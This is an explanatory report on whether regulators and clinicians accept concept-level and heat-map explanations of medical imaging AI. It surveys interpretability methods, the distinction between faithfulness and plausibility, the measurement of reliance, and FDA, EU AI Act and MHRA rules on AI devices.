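# Do regulators and clinicians accept concept-level explanations as grounds for trusting perception systems?

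## Concept explanations, heat maps and what trusting them would mean

A perception system is an AI program that turns images or other sensor data into findings, such as "nodule" on a chest X-ray, "tumour" on a tissue slide or "pedestrian" in a view through a windscreen. Most current systems are deep neural networks, which process an image through many layers of arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers. Training on labelled examples sets those numbers, so nobody writes down the rule that separates a nodule from a rib. Even when such a network is very accurate, it can leave the person who must act on its output with nothing else to check.

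Explainable AI methods present a reason, or something that looks like one, alongside a system's answer. This may be a coloured overlay on the image, a list of features such as "irregular border", or a similar case from the training data. Developers often present these displays as a way to earn the trust of doctors and regulators. How much trust a display could deserve depends first on what the viewer can learn from it, which varies considerably between methods.

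One imaginary case can illustrate all of them. A patient arrives at hospital short of breath, and a system checks the chest X-ray for signs of heart failure. The film shows an enlarged heart and, at the base of the right lung, a pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. The fluid blurs the normally sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs. A small letter "R" near the edge of the film marks the patient's right side. The system's output is "heart failure", with a probability of 76%.

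### Heat maps

A heat map, or saliency map, is a coloured overlay that purports to mark the parts of an image that most influence the output. The most direct way to make one is to cover parts of the image in turn. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. On the example film, the probability might fall from 76% to 40% when the square hides the blurred corner, but hardly change when it hides a shoulder. A plot of these drops is called an occlusion map.

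The technique needs no access to the inside of the network, so a hospital could in principle try it on a sealed commercial product. However, the model has to run again for every position of the square, and Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, point out that masking methods can need thousands of runs for one digitised tissue slide. They add that a block of solid colour looks unlike any tissue, which distorts the result because part of the drop may be a reaction to the block itself.

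Gradient-based maps are much cheaper. The best-known method comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, and it works on the last convolutional layer of the network. That layer holds many small grids of numbers, called feature maps. Each responds to some visual pattern and preserves roughly where in the image the pattern occurs. For every cell of every grid, Grad-CAM computes a gradient, meaning how much the heart-failure score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. The average of the gradients over a grid becomes that grid's weight:

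weight of grid k = average over all cells of ∂(score) / ∂(cell value in grid k)

The method multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together, sets every negative total to zero and stretches the result over the X-ray. On the example film this might leave a red blur over the right lung base and another over the heart.

The map is coarse, only 14 by 14 cells in some of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. It also shows only evidence for the answer, because the method sets negative totals to zero. If clear upper lungs counted against heart failure, the standard picture would not show this.

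Occlusion maps and Grad-CAM are both post hoc explanations, computed afterwards for a model that wasn't built to be interpretable. A heat map can also be part of the model. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) cut each chest X-ray into 64 squares, had the network score each one separately, and based the answer on the plain average of the scores. Their map displays those scores, red for and blue against, so it shows each square's actual contribution. On ten common findings, the model performed almost as well as the ordinary version of the same network, with an AUROC of 0.907 against 0.908. AUROC measures how well a model separates positive from negative cases (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). But a model of this type cannot combine evidence from distant parts of the film. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of pulmonary congestion, with its enlarged heart and changes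 in both lungs, which is worryingly similar to the case of the patient with heart failure.

Every kind of heat map shows a location. A red patch at the base of the right lung could mark fluid, pneumonia, an old scar or a speck on the detector, and the viewer has to decide which.

### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) set out to explain a network in terms of named concepts without rebuilding it. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the heart-failure model uses pleural effusions. She collects X-rays that show an effusion and a random set for comparison, runs them all through the network and records the values at one internal layer. She can treat each image's values as a point in a space with one dimension per value. She then trains a simple classifier to find the flat boundary that best separates the two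 groups of points. The concept activation vector is the arrow at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the effusion side. It gives the direction in which the network's internal state moves as an image becomes more "effusion-like". *FastCAV* (2025) computed such vectors for pleural fluid and other chest X-ray concepts, taking the concept labels from radiologists' written reports.

The sensitivity score compares that direction with the direction in which the heart-failure score climbs fastest:

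sensitivity = (gradient of the heart-failure score at that layer) · (concept activation vector)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. In a toy layer with two numbers, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a vector of (0.8, 0.6) give a sensitivity of 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28. This is positive, so a small step towards "effusion" would raise the heart-failure score for this film. Kim and colleagues then summarise a whole class with the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"), which is the fraction of its films with positive sensitivity. If 90 of 100 heart-failure films have positive sensitivity, the score is 0.9.

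The summary counts only the sign of each effect, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every film can still score 1.0. Another problem, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge, is that any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some vector. To guard against this, they repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random comparison images, and keep only concepts whose scores differ reliably from 0.5.

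The result describes how the network treats heart-failure X-rays in general, so it is useful mainly to a developer or an auditor. It does not establish whether the model found an effusion in a particular patient, which is what the doctor reading the X-ray would want to know.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model does list what it found in this patient, and it must compute its answer from that list. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe it as two functions in a row:

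c = g(x), then y = f(c)

Here x is the image, c the list of predicted concepts and y the answer. The image can affect the answer only through c.

Suppose the model uses three concepts, and g gives the example film 0.9 for pleural effusion, 0.8 for enlarged heart and 0.2 for congested vessels in the upper lungs. Let f be the weighted sum −3 + 2.5 × effusion + 2 × heart + 1.5 × vessels. The sum is 1.15, which the logistic formula converts into a probability of 76%. The radiologist looks at the blurred corner and recognises a scar from an old infection, with no fluid, so she changes "effusion" from 0.9 to 0. The sum falls to −1.1 and the probability to 25%, which changes the answer to "no". This kind of correction is called a concept intervention. With a heat map, she could disagree with the highlighted region, but she couldn't enter a correction and see how it affects the answer.

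Koh and colleagues tried the design on X-rays of knees with osteoarthritis, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.418 for their better versions and 0.441 for an ordinary network. Replacing two predicted concepts with the true values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The true values came from readings already in the dataset, not from radiologists correcting the system as they used it, so the result shows what accurate corrections could achieve but not whether busy people would make them. One version, trained with too little weight on getting the concepts right, did slightly worse after correction.

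The choice of concepts also matters. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2024), in *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays*, began with 28 phrases that a radiologist had picked out of written reports. The model's top-scoring concept was correct only 27.3% of the time. After the radiologist merged the phrases into six groups, the figure rose to 97.1%. But the task was to distinguish cancerous from healthy scans, and one of the six groups is "Unremarkable", meaning a healthy scan, so for those scans the explanation more or less restates the answer. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) reports that many recent models instead rely on concepts that software generates or that have no agreed name. A list of those hardly counts as a concept explanation in the sense used here, which requires features that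 a person can name and check.

### Prototypes and labelled boxes

Doctors often reason from cases, and prototype models imitate this. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a network with a small set of prototypes for each possible answer, ten per class in its experiments with bird photographs. Training ties each prototype to a patch of a training image, so the prototype can be displayed. The network compares each part of a new image with every prototype, keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, and computes the answer as a weighted sum of these similarities. The heart-failure version would show the blurred corner of the patient's film beside a blurred corner from an earlier patient with heart failure.

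A prototype explanation shows the viewer a location in the image and a patch to compare it with, but doesn't name what the two patches have in common. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that prototypes can leave it unclear whether texture, shape or something else drives the match. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also warn that the numbers behind a displayed patch may depend on pixels outside it.

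The labelled boxes on a driving system's display are outputs of the perception system rather than explanations, although the two look similar on a screen. A box marked "pedestrian" around a figure is the same kind of output as a box marked "pleural effusion" on an X-ray. The driver can usefully compare the box with the road, but it doesn't show why the system classified the figure as a pedestrian.

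Whether the box explains why the car braked depends on how the software is connected. If the braking software receives only the list of detected objects, the list works like the concept layer of a bottleneck model, and deleting "pedestrian" would cancel the braking. Alternatively, one network may produce the boxes and the braking command in parallel from the same camera image. Koh and colleagues observe that in models with this layout, editing a concept has no effect on the answer. The driver cannot tell which design the car uses, because the screen would look the same in both.

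| Display | What it might show on the example film | Kind of information | Does the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion map | Red where a grey square lowers the score | Where | No, it is a test of the finished model |
| Grad-CAM map | Red blur over the right lung base and heart | Where | No, it comes afterwards |
| Patch scores | Red and blue squares | Where, for and against | Yes |
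| Concept activation vector | "Effusion raises the score in 90 of 100 heart-failure films" | What the model is sensitive to | No, it comes afterwards |
| Concept bottleneck | "Effusion 0.9, enlarged heart 0.8" | What the model recognised | Yes |
| Prototype | "This corner resembles that one" | Where, and which earlier case | Yes |
| Labelled box | A box marked "pleural effusion" | An output: what and where | Only if a later step uses it |

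### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what the model computed, and plausible to the extent that it looks right to a human expert. Wienholt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a thought experiment in which every X-ray with a fracture carries the marker "R", every X-ray without one carries "L", and a network has learned to read the letter and ignore the bones. One explanation method highlights the letter, and another highlights bones at random. Only the first is faithful, but a radiologist looking for fractures would probably find the second more sensible, and a test that counts how often the highlight lands on a fracture would also score it higher.

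For pleural effusions, Wienholt and colleagues found that the brightest spot of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline drawn by radiologists in 31% of cases, while a radiologist pointing at the effusion hit the outline in 72%. The low figure might mean that the maps describe the model badly, or that they describe it well and the model was using something other than the fluid. Overlap with an expert's outline measures plausibility, so it cannot show which is true.

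Measuring faithfulness requires altering the model or its input. Selvaraju and colleagues occluded patches of the input image and tested whether Grad-CAM highlighted the ones whose removal changed the score. Grad-CAM did better than the rival methods, but its rank correlation with the occlusion results was a modest 0.25 (1 would be perfect agreement). Selvaraju and colleagues also expected faithfulness to trade off against readability, since a completely faithful explanation would be the whole network, which nobody can read. Innani and colleagues distinguish the two properties as "causal validity" and "causability", and hold that clinical trust needs both.

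A heat map that faithfully shows what the model used is valuable for catching mistakes, even when it looks implausible. If it highlights the letter "R" in the image, the radiologist has reason to disregard the model's answer. An unfaithful map that highlighted the lung base whatever the model did would reassure her even when the model was wrong.

### Who accepts an explanation, and as what

When people say that explanations build trust in a system, they may have a regulator, a user or a court in mind, and acceptance means something different for each.

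A regulator accepts an explanation if it treats the explanation as evidence that the device is safe. The maker of the heart-failure system might submit its concept lists along with its accuracy figures. If the reviewers would have approved the system without the lists, the regulator has accepted the device but not the explanation.

For a user, the test of an explanation is whether it helps her rely on the system better. She should follow the system more often when it is right, or less often when it is wrong, without an equal loss in the other case. If a doctor likes the heat map, or feels surer of her diagnosis after seeing it, that doesn't show that she relies on the system better.

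For a court, accepting an explanation means letting it shift blame. Suppose the system wrongly answered "yes", the radiologist agreed, and unnecessary treatment harmed the patient. The radiologist might argue that she checked the stated reasons and they looked sound. The patient's lawyer might answer that the heat map plainly highlighted a letter at the edge of the film and she signed the report anyway. The same display could support either side, and it could also bring the manufacturer into the case.

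Innani and colleagues define two more related terms. "Justifiability" means that someone can reasonably defend the use of a model with evidence such as validation data, which is close to the regulator's concern. "Contestability" means that pathologists and patients can inspect, challenge and override an output. Their example is a pathologist who overrides a suggested cancer grade and notes the disagreement in the report, a record that a court might later want to read.

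A tool can be accepted before its explanations are. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European oncology society ESMO, that considered AI tools for predicting the course or treatment of cancer. The panel treated performance and generalisability as essential, and explainability as recommended but not mandatory. Innani and colleagues argue that explanations are not always necessary but contribute strongly to trust, above all in early adoption and high-stakes decisions.

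### Measuring reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's advice too much weight relative to one's own judgement or other evidence. Researchers cannot observe this tendency directly in experiments, but they can observe over-reliance, which is following the AI's advice when it is wrong. Error detection is the share of wrong advice that readers reject, so readers who follow 60% of the wrong advice detect 40% of the errors.

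An invented example shows why a study has to report error detection separately from accuracy. An AI answers "heart failure, yes or no?" for 100 films and is right on 80. One group of readers sees only its answers. Another group also sees explanations, and follows the AI more often both when it is right and when it is wrong.

| | Answers only | Answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Reader follows right advice | 85% of 80 = 68 | 95% of 80 = 76 |
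| Reader follows wrong advice | 50% of 20 = 10 | 60% of 20 = 12 |
| Errors caught | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Correct final answers | 68 + 10 = 78 | 76 + 8 = 84 |

Readers caught fewer of the AI's mistakes when they saw explanations, even though their accuracy rose from 78% to 84%. A study that reported only accuracy would therefore make the explanations look like a success. Readers had become more willing to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, which raises accuracy when the AI is usually right. If it is right four times out of five, a one-point rise in the rate of agreement with right advice adds four times as much to accuracy as a one-point rise in agreement with wrong advice takes away. In this example, over-reliance (the rate of agreement with wrong advice) could have risen from 50% to 90% before the accuracy gain disappeared, and readers would then have caught only 2 errors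 in 20. A reader who always agrees with the AI gets 80 films right, more than the more sceptical group without explanations, but catches no errors. The more often the AI is right, the less overall accuracy depends on whether readers catch its errors.

The explanations may still have helped patients overall. They led readers to accept eight more right answers and to miss two more wrong ones. Patients were worse off if a missed error does more than four times the harm of a needless rejection, and better off if it does less. The accuracy figure alone is not enough to work this out.

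The arithmetic is this simple only because the question has two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one always gives the right one. A radiologist choosing among ten diagnoses can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. Error detection is also harder to measure than accuracy, because it is calculated from only 20 of the 100 films. With a single reader, a fall from 10 caught errors to 8 could easily be chance. Experimenters therefore have to make sure they include enough wrong advice. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, fixed the same proportion as in the example, with eight right predictions and two wrong ones for each participant, and needed several hundred participants to compare the groups.

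## What medical device regulators say about explanations

The maker of the heart-failure system normally has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the software is safe and effective before a hospital in the United States can buy it. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) sets out what makers of AI devices should put in their applications, from training data to cybersecurity, and includes a short passage on explanations.

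The document is a draft, and even a final version would not be legally binding. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and a company may take another approach if it meets the underlying law. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version on its lower-priority "B-list". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on October 2 that finalising it had become a top priority for the following twelve months. The text was still a draft at that point, 21 months after publication, so its wording on explanations could change.

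### Explanations as part of the screen

The passage on explanations is in Appendix B, which covers transparency. FDA uses "transparency" to mean communicating a device's performance and design in a form people can understand and act on, which is much broader than explanation. A label stating how often the system misses heart failure in older women counts as transparency, although it gives no reason for any particular answer.

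FDA devotes three sentences to explanations. It says that explainability tools and visualisations can make a model more transparent and raise a user's confidence in its output. Makers could build these tools into the user interface, but FDA does not require them to. It warns that the tools could "significantly mislead users" if they are not well designed and validated for the people who will use them, so makers should develop and validate them "through appropriate testing".

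The phrase "validated for the target user group" suggests tests on users, but it doesn't specify whether they have to catch more errors or only read the display correctly. A company could ask radiologists what the red area on a heat map means and find that they all answer correctly, even if the map is unfaithful to how the system reached its answer. Or the map could be faithful and well understood, and radiologists could still follow the system's wrong answers as often as before.

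The benefit FDA names, confidence, is also doubtful, because a heat map can make a radiologist surer of wrong answers as well as right ones. Elsewhere in the appendix, the agency reports that appropriate transparency information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device, which benefits the manufacturer but not necessarily patients.

In the rest of the draft, heat maps appear mainly as display settings. FDA asks makers to describe the elements a user can switch on and off, such as "overlays, quality indicators, or heatmaps", and how these settings might affect the user's decisions. The labelling should explain any visualisation that adds context to the output. A maker may also count part of the display as a safeguard, for example against radiologists misreading the 76% probability, but must then analyse separately whether the safeguard works. FDA also cautions that telling users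 about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. If the heart-failure system did badly on patients X-rayed lying down, an on-screen notice would probably not make it acceptable.

FDA addresses the limits of explanation most openly in Appendix D of the draft, on usability. It contrasts a simple decision tree, which a user can follow, with a deep neural network, which may not be feasible to explain completely "even with comprehensive information on its inputs, nodes, and weights". Users may then be unable to check for themselves whether a recommendation is appropriate. The agency infers that AI devices are prone to errors of use and interpretation. It expects more difficulty when users have little training in reading model outputs, the situation is urgent, no biological mechanism is evident, or updates change the model.

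At this point, FDA recommends studying the users. It does not ask companies to use models that people can follow. For more complex devices, it suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they then did. Companies should run formal human factors tests for tasks where a user's mistake could cause serious harm. For other tasks, submitting a usability evaluation is optional.

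The contrast between decision trees and deep networks leaves out intermediate designs such as concept bottleneck models. A radiologist using one can check the formula that leads from the finding "pleural effusion" to the diagnosis "heart failure" and compare the finding with the film, but she cannot follow how the network arrived at the finding. A company with such a model would have to make its own case for why regulators should give any weight to this partial readability.

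### What counts as proof

An AI system can give the right answer for the wrong reason, like the fracture detector that relies on the letter "R" at the edge of the film. The FDA describes the same problem in melanoma photographs that include a ruler and in datasets where one machine produced all the images of diseased patients. A model may learn to detect the ruler or the machine instead of the disease, and its predictions will seem accurate until it is used on images of patients without those cues.

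A faithful heat map is one way to discover this, but the remedy FDA recommends is better test data. Test cases should generally come from hospitals that did not supply the training data, and the model's developers should have no access to them. FDA suggests, as an example, that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Makers should also break down the results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, site and equipment. FDA acknowledges that false clues are particularly hard to identify in complex models, whose variables may mean nothing to a human, and says that "for this reason" an evaluation depends on the quality, diversity and quantity of the test data.

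The weakness of this approach, which the agency also points out, is that the model will pass if the test data contain the same false clue. Suppose every hospital in the study X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. The heart-failure system could learn to recognise the portable machine, and testing at three sites, or even thirty, would not reveal this unless someone analysed the two kinds of film separately. A faithful explanation might reveal it. Companies are free to use heat maps to look for such clues during development and to submit the results, but the draft gives them little incentive to do so.

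FDA's reviewers get information that no doctor sees. FDA wants a description of the model's architecture, features and training that is detailed enough for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent one. But the case of the ruler shows that even knowing exactly how a network was built may not reveal what it learned.

For tools that help doctors interpret images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares how well clinicians do with and without the device. FDA distinguishes these studies from standalone tests, which compare the model's output with the correct answer and involve no user. The agency prefers reader studies for decision aids because they measure the benefit "in the hands of the intended user".

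If the device displays explanations, the reader study tests them along with the rest of the device. This gives some protection, because the results would show if a display was so misleading that radiologists did worse with the device than without it. However, comparing performance with and without the device cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer. That would require a third condition in which radiologists saw only the answer, which the recommended comparison does not include.

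The usual measures of success are another problem. The measures that FDA lists for yes-or-no diagnoses include sensitivity (the share of sick patients that the test finds) and specificity (the share of healthy patients that it clears), but not how often readers catch the AI's errors. In the invented example of the 100 films, both groups of readers could have passed a reader study, and the group that caught fewer of the AI's errors would have scored better.

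### The exemption for advice that a doctor can review

In one part of US law, showing the reasons for a recommendation does change how the government treats the software. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, and FDA does not regulate them as devices. The provision on decision support is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out its four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

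- The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system such as an electrocardiograph.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

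The first condition excludes every system that reads X-rays or tissue slides, even though the last seems to invite explainable AI. Congress wrote this exclusion into the statute as the opening exception, "unless the function is intended to" handle such images or signals, so FDA could not waive it in guidance. The part about reviewing the basis applies only to software that the exception does not cover, so even a perfect explanation would not exempt the heart-failure system.

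FDA has some say over what counts as a medical image and what counts as analysis, and it interprets both terms broadly. It counts pathology and dermatology pictures as medical images, along with X-rays and scans. It also includes pictures taken for another purpose if the software analyses them for a medical one. Determining the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule counts as analysis.

Two FDA officials illustrated the boundary with pairs of examples in a webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). In one example, a program takes a radiologist's findings, drafts a summary for the report and suggests a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against it. If the program also analyses the image to generate the findings, it is a device.

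The line between regulated and exempt software falls between the two stages of a concept bottleneck model. The first stage, which turns an X-ray into "effusion, enlarged heart", is always regulated. The second, which turns those findings into "heart failure", resembles the exempt program if a radiologist supplies the findings. It might even qualify if another device supplies them, since FDA treats summary information about the output of legally marketed detection software as medical information. The second stage would still have to meet the other conditions, and it might well fail for a breathless patient in an emergency department, because FDA considers professionals making critical, time-sensitive decisions unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice.

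To let a doctor review the basis, FDA recommends a plain-language account of the software's purpose, inputs, general method, underlying data and clinical validation results. The account of the method "could include, for example, the logic". For the individual patient, the software should present relevant information and flag anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the inputs. A product could do all of this without showing how it weighed the facts of the case. Most of the "basis" is general background about the model, closer to the leaflet in a medicine box than to a concept explanation.

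Faruq and Deoras connect the condition to automation bias. They distinguish following incorrect advice from failing to act because no prompt appeared, and note that the bias grows under time pressure, when users cannot adequately consider other information. An explanation does little to prevent failures to act, because if the heart-failure system doesn't flag a patient, the radiologist may have no output to question.

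The 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version but left most of FDA's policy in place, according to the law firm Covington. It mainly relaxed the policy for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. In 2022, FDA had expected a list of options. Covington also noted that FDA announced the revision as being about AI but did not directly address how AI products could meet the conditions. This leaves open how a doctor would review the basis of a neural network's advice.

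### The joint principles of 2024

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a short set of principles. The regulators define a device's logic as information about how it reached an output, and explainability as the degree to which a person can understand that logic. They say makers should communicate a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic.

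The principles are not binding, and a company whose model has no readable logic can still follow them by communicating the other information they call for. As in the later FDA draft, the regulators welcome explanations but do not require them.

### The EU AI Act

European law goes further. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it. Under the EU's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation, most software that informs diagnosis needs such an assessment. The AI Act adds to the requirements of the Regulation, which calls for reliable performance and clear instructions but has no rule on explaining individual outputs.

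Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its "deployers", such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output". Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge of the system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

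These duties are legally binding, unlike the FDA's recommendations. Manufacturers must make the output interpretable, but not necessarily with a heat map or a list of concepts. For the heart-failure system, a well-calibrated probability with clear instructions might be enough, though the articles do not settle this. A manufacturer could argue that a radiologist interprets "76%" correctly if she knows that about 76 of 100 such patients turn out to have heart failure. A stricter assessor could reply that the radiologist cannot sensibly override an answer without knowing the basis for it.

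Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation, but it will rarely help a patient whose X-ray a medical device has read. It covers decisions based on the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, whereas medical devices normally become high-risk through product law. Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients, so a tool that decided who sees a doctor first could qualify as high-risk both ways. Even then, the hospital would have to explain only the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, which it could do in a conversation without any technical explanation of the model.

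None of this applies to medical devices yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The duties as now written may never apply to devices, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving device law to a part of the Act where Articles 13 and 14 would not apply directly.

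The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board issued joint guidance in June 2025 for products covered by both the AI Act and EU medical device law. They treat the two laws as complementary, so a manufacturer must meet the requirements of both but can document them in one technical file. It cannot use an interpretable output to justify weaker clinical evidence.

### The UK's AI Airlock

The MHRA has treated explainability as an open problem. Its AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox that began in 2024, lets companies and the regulator try out ways of testing products that existing rules fit badly. Explainability was one of the themes of the pilot phase, though the Airlock creates no duty to provide explanations. The product for that theme was a tool from Lenus Health that predicts how patients with chronic lung disease will fare. It works from health records, so the reasons it gives are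 items such as past admissions, which a doctor can look up. The findings apply only partly to systems that read images, because these must first recognise the feature they give as a reason.

### Interface or evidence?

| Text | Status | Position on explaining outputs |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices, 2025 | Draft, not binding | Welcomed, with a warning that they can mislead |
| Section 520(o)(1)(E), US | Law | Reviewable basis required for exemption, which image analysis cannot get |
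| US, UK and Canadian principles, 2024 | Not binding | Welcomed "when available" |
| EU Medical Devices Regulation, 2017 | Law | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Law, from August 2028 for devices | Users must be able to interpret outputs; no method prescribed |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Law | Right to an explanation, seldom relevant to devices |
| UK AI Airlock | Sandbox | Under study |

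On one reading of these texts, regulators regard an explanation as part of the user interface, which the maker should validate like any other part, and not as proof that the device is safe. The FDA draft fits this reading closely. The AI Act fits it less well, because a system whose users cannot interpret its output would break the law however accurate it was. But the Act sets accuracy requirements in a separate article, and an interpretable system must still meet them.

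The US exemption is the strongest text against this reading. Congress dropped FDA's device requirements altogether partly because a doctor can examine the grounds for the software's recommendation and decide for herself. The law relies on doctors to catch the software's mistakes, and does not require the maker to show the FDA how often they do. It therefore treats explanation as a substitute for evidence of safety, not just as a feature of the screen.

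Congress did not extend this exemption to software that analyses images, so it doesn't overturn the reading for perception systems. The reason for treating images differently is not obvious. A radiologist who sees "pleural effusion present" can check the film, which is arguably easier than checking a risk score calculated from thousands of patient records. Congress more likely wanted to preserve existing practice, since FDA notes that it had regulated such products as devices for many years. If so, the exclusion is weak evidence that lawmakers judged explanations of image analysis to be untrustworthy. The maker of the heart-failure system still has to win authorisation on other evidence, whatever reasons the system displays.

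## What authorised radiology and pathology products show their users

In the United States, what the heart-failure system may show a radiologist depends on the kind of product its maker asks FDA to authorise. FDA sorts radiology software into classes by purpose, and the rule for each class describes what the software does and what evidence the maker must supply. A company whose product fits an existing class usually files a 510(k), an application in which it argues that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If nothing comparable exists, the company can file a De Novo request. If FDA grants the request, it creates a new class that later products can join.

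### Triage software may not point

Triage software changes the order in which doctors look at images. Viz.ai's ContaCT established the class when FDA authorised it in February 2018. According to the indications reproduced by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, it analyses CT angiograms (scans of the blood vessels) and alerts a neurovascular specialist when it detects a possible blockage in a large vessel of the brain.

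FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) added this type of software to the federal regulations as 21 CFR 892.2080. By definition, such software may not mark any part of the image, otherwise direct the doctor's attention to one, or remove cases from the reading queue.

A triage product cannot show a heat map, because a heat map directs attention to a location. A list of concepts doesn't do that, but the entry for triage software in FDA's *Product Classification* seems to exclude it too, because the device provides no information from the image analysis "other than triage and notification". A triage version of the heart-failure system could move the breathless patient's film to the top of the queue, but it could not show the red blur over the lung base or the line "effusion 0.9".

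The software may well have location information that it does not show the user. Innolitics describes a triage product for screening mammograms whose algorithm looks for suspicious regions, but the radiologist receives only a flag on the whole examination.

FDA's list of risks suggests a reason for this limit. The list includes doctors using a triage alert to interpret the image or aid diagnosis, which is outside the product's intended use. To enter the class, makers must show that the triage works, for example that specialists open urgent scans sooner, and report how accurate the algorithm is on its own. They don't have to show that doctors diagnose better with it. A red patch on the scan would encourage doctors to use the product for diagnosis, which makers don't have to test. Without the patch, however, a radiologist who gets a false alarm has to search the whole image without knowing what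 set off the alert.

### Software that marks or judges findings

FDA has a separate class, 892.2070, for detection software, which it calls "medical image analyzers". Ridley's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* lists its uses as finding breast cancer on mammograms and lung nodules or tooth decay on X-rays. Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD* explains that these products mark regions of interest for the clinician.

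Diagnostic software also gives information about what a finding is. Class 892.2060 covers programs that characterise a lesion as suspicious for cancer, and class 892.2090 covers programs that combine detection with diagnosis. Class 892.2090 began with OsteoDetect, a program for finding wrist fractures. *FDA Defines Radiological Computer Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* (Hyman, 2018) quotes FDA's definition of the class, which covers the "detection, localization, and characterization" of findings. OsteoDetect may therefore point to a suspected fracture, whereas ContaCT's class does not allow it to point to a suspected blockage. Mammography products differ in the same way. FDA (2021) cleared MammoScreen 2.0 in class 892.2090, so it may show the radiologist where a suspicious finding is, which the mammography triage product may not do.

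| Class | What the software does | Who picks out the place in the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Triage, 892.2080 | Reorders the reading list and sends alerts | The doctor, unaided |
| Detection, 892.2070 | Marks places to look at | The software |
| Diagnosis, 892.2060 | Characterises a suspicious lesion | Typically the doctor |
| Detection and diagnosis, 892.2090 | Finds, locates and characterises | The software |

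In the online edition of the federal regulations, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* requires the maker to show that the device "improves reader performance" in the intended population. Adding a heat map to a triage product would therefore change what the product claims to do, and the maker would need a different class and different evidence. The map would count as a diagnostic claim if its colours stood for the probability of cancer, though a patch that only marks where to look is closer to detection. This follows from the general wording of the triage and cancer-diagnosis rules, which don't mention heat maps by name.

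The cancer-diagnosis rule also says that the device characterises lesions "based on features or information extracted from the images" and gives the user information about them. Either a display reading "irregular border, 0.8" or a score alone would fit that description. The maker can choose either, as long as readers perform better with the product than without it.

### Whether radiologists would notice the errors

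Harrison.ai recently petitioned FDA to let manufacturers that already had a clearance in these classes release further products without a new 510(k), subject to conditions such as a plan for monitoring them after release. FDA (2025) invited comments on the petition and listed the factors it weighs in such cases. One is whether users could readily detect harmful changes in a device "by visual examination or other means" before anyone is hurt. A radiologist's ability to check a device can therefore help to replace advance review by the agency, much as a doctor's ability to review the basis of advice does for software that doesn't analyse images.

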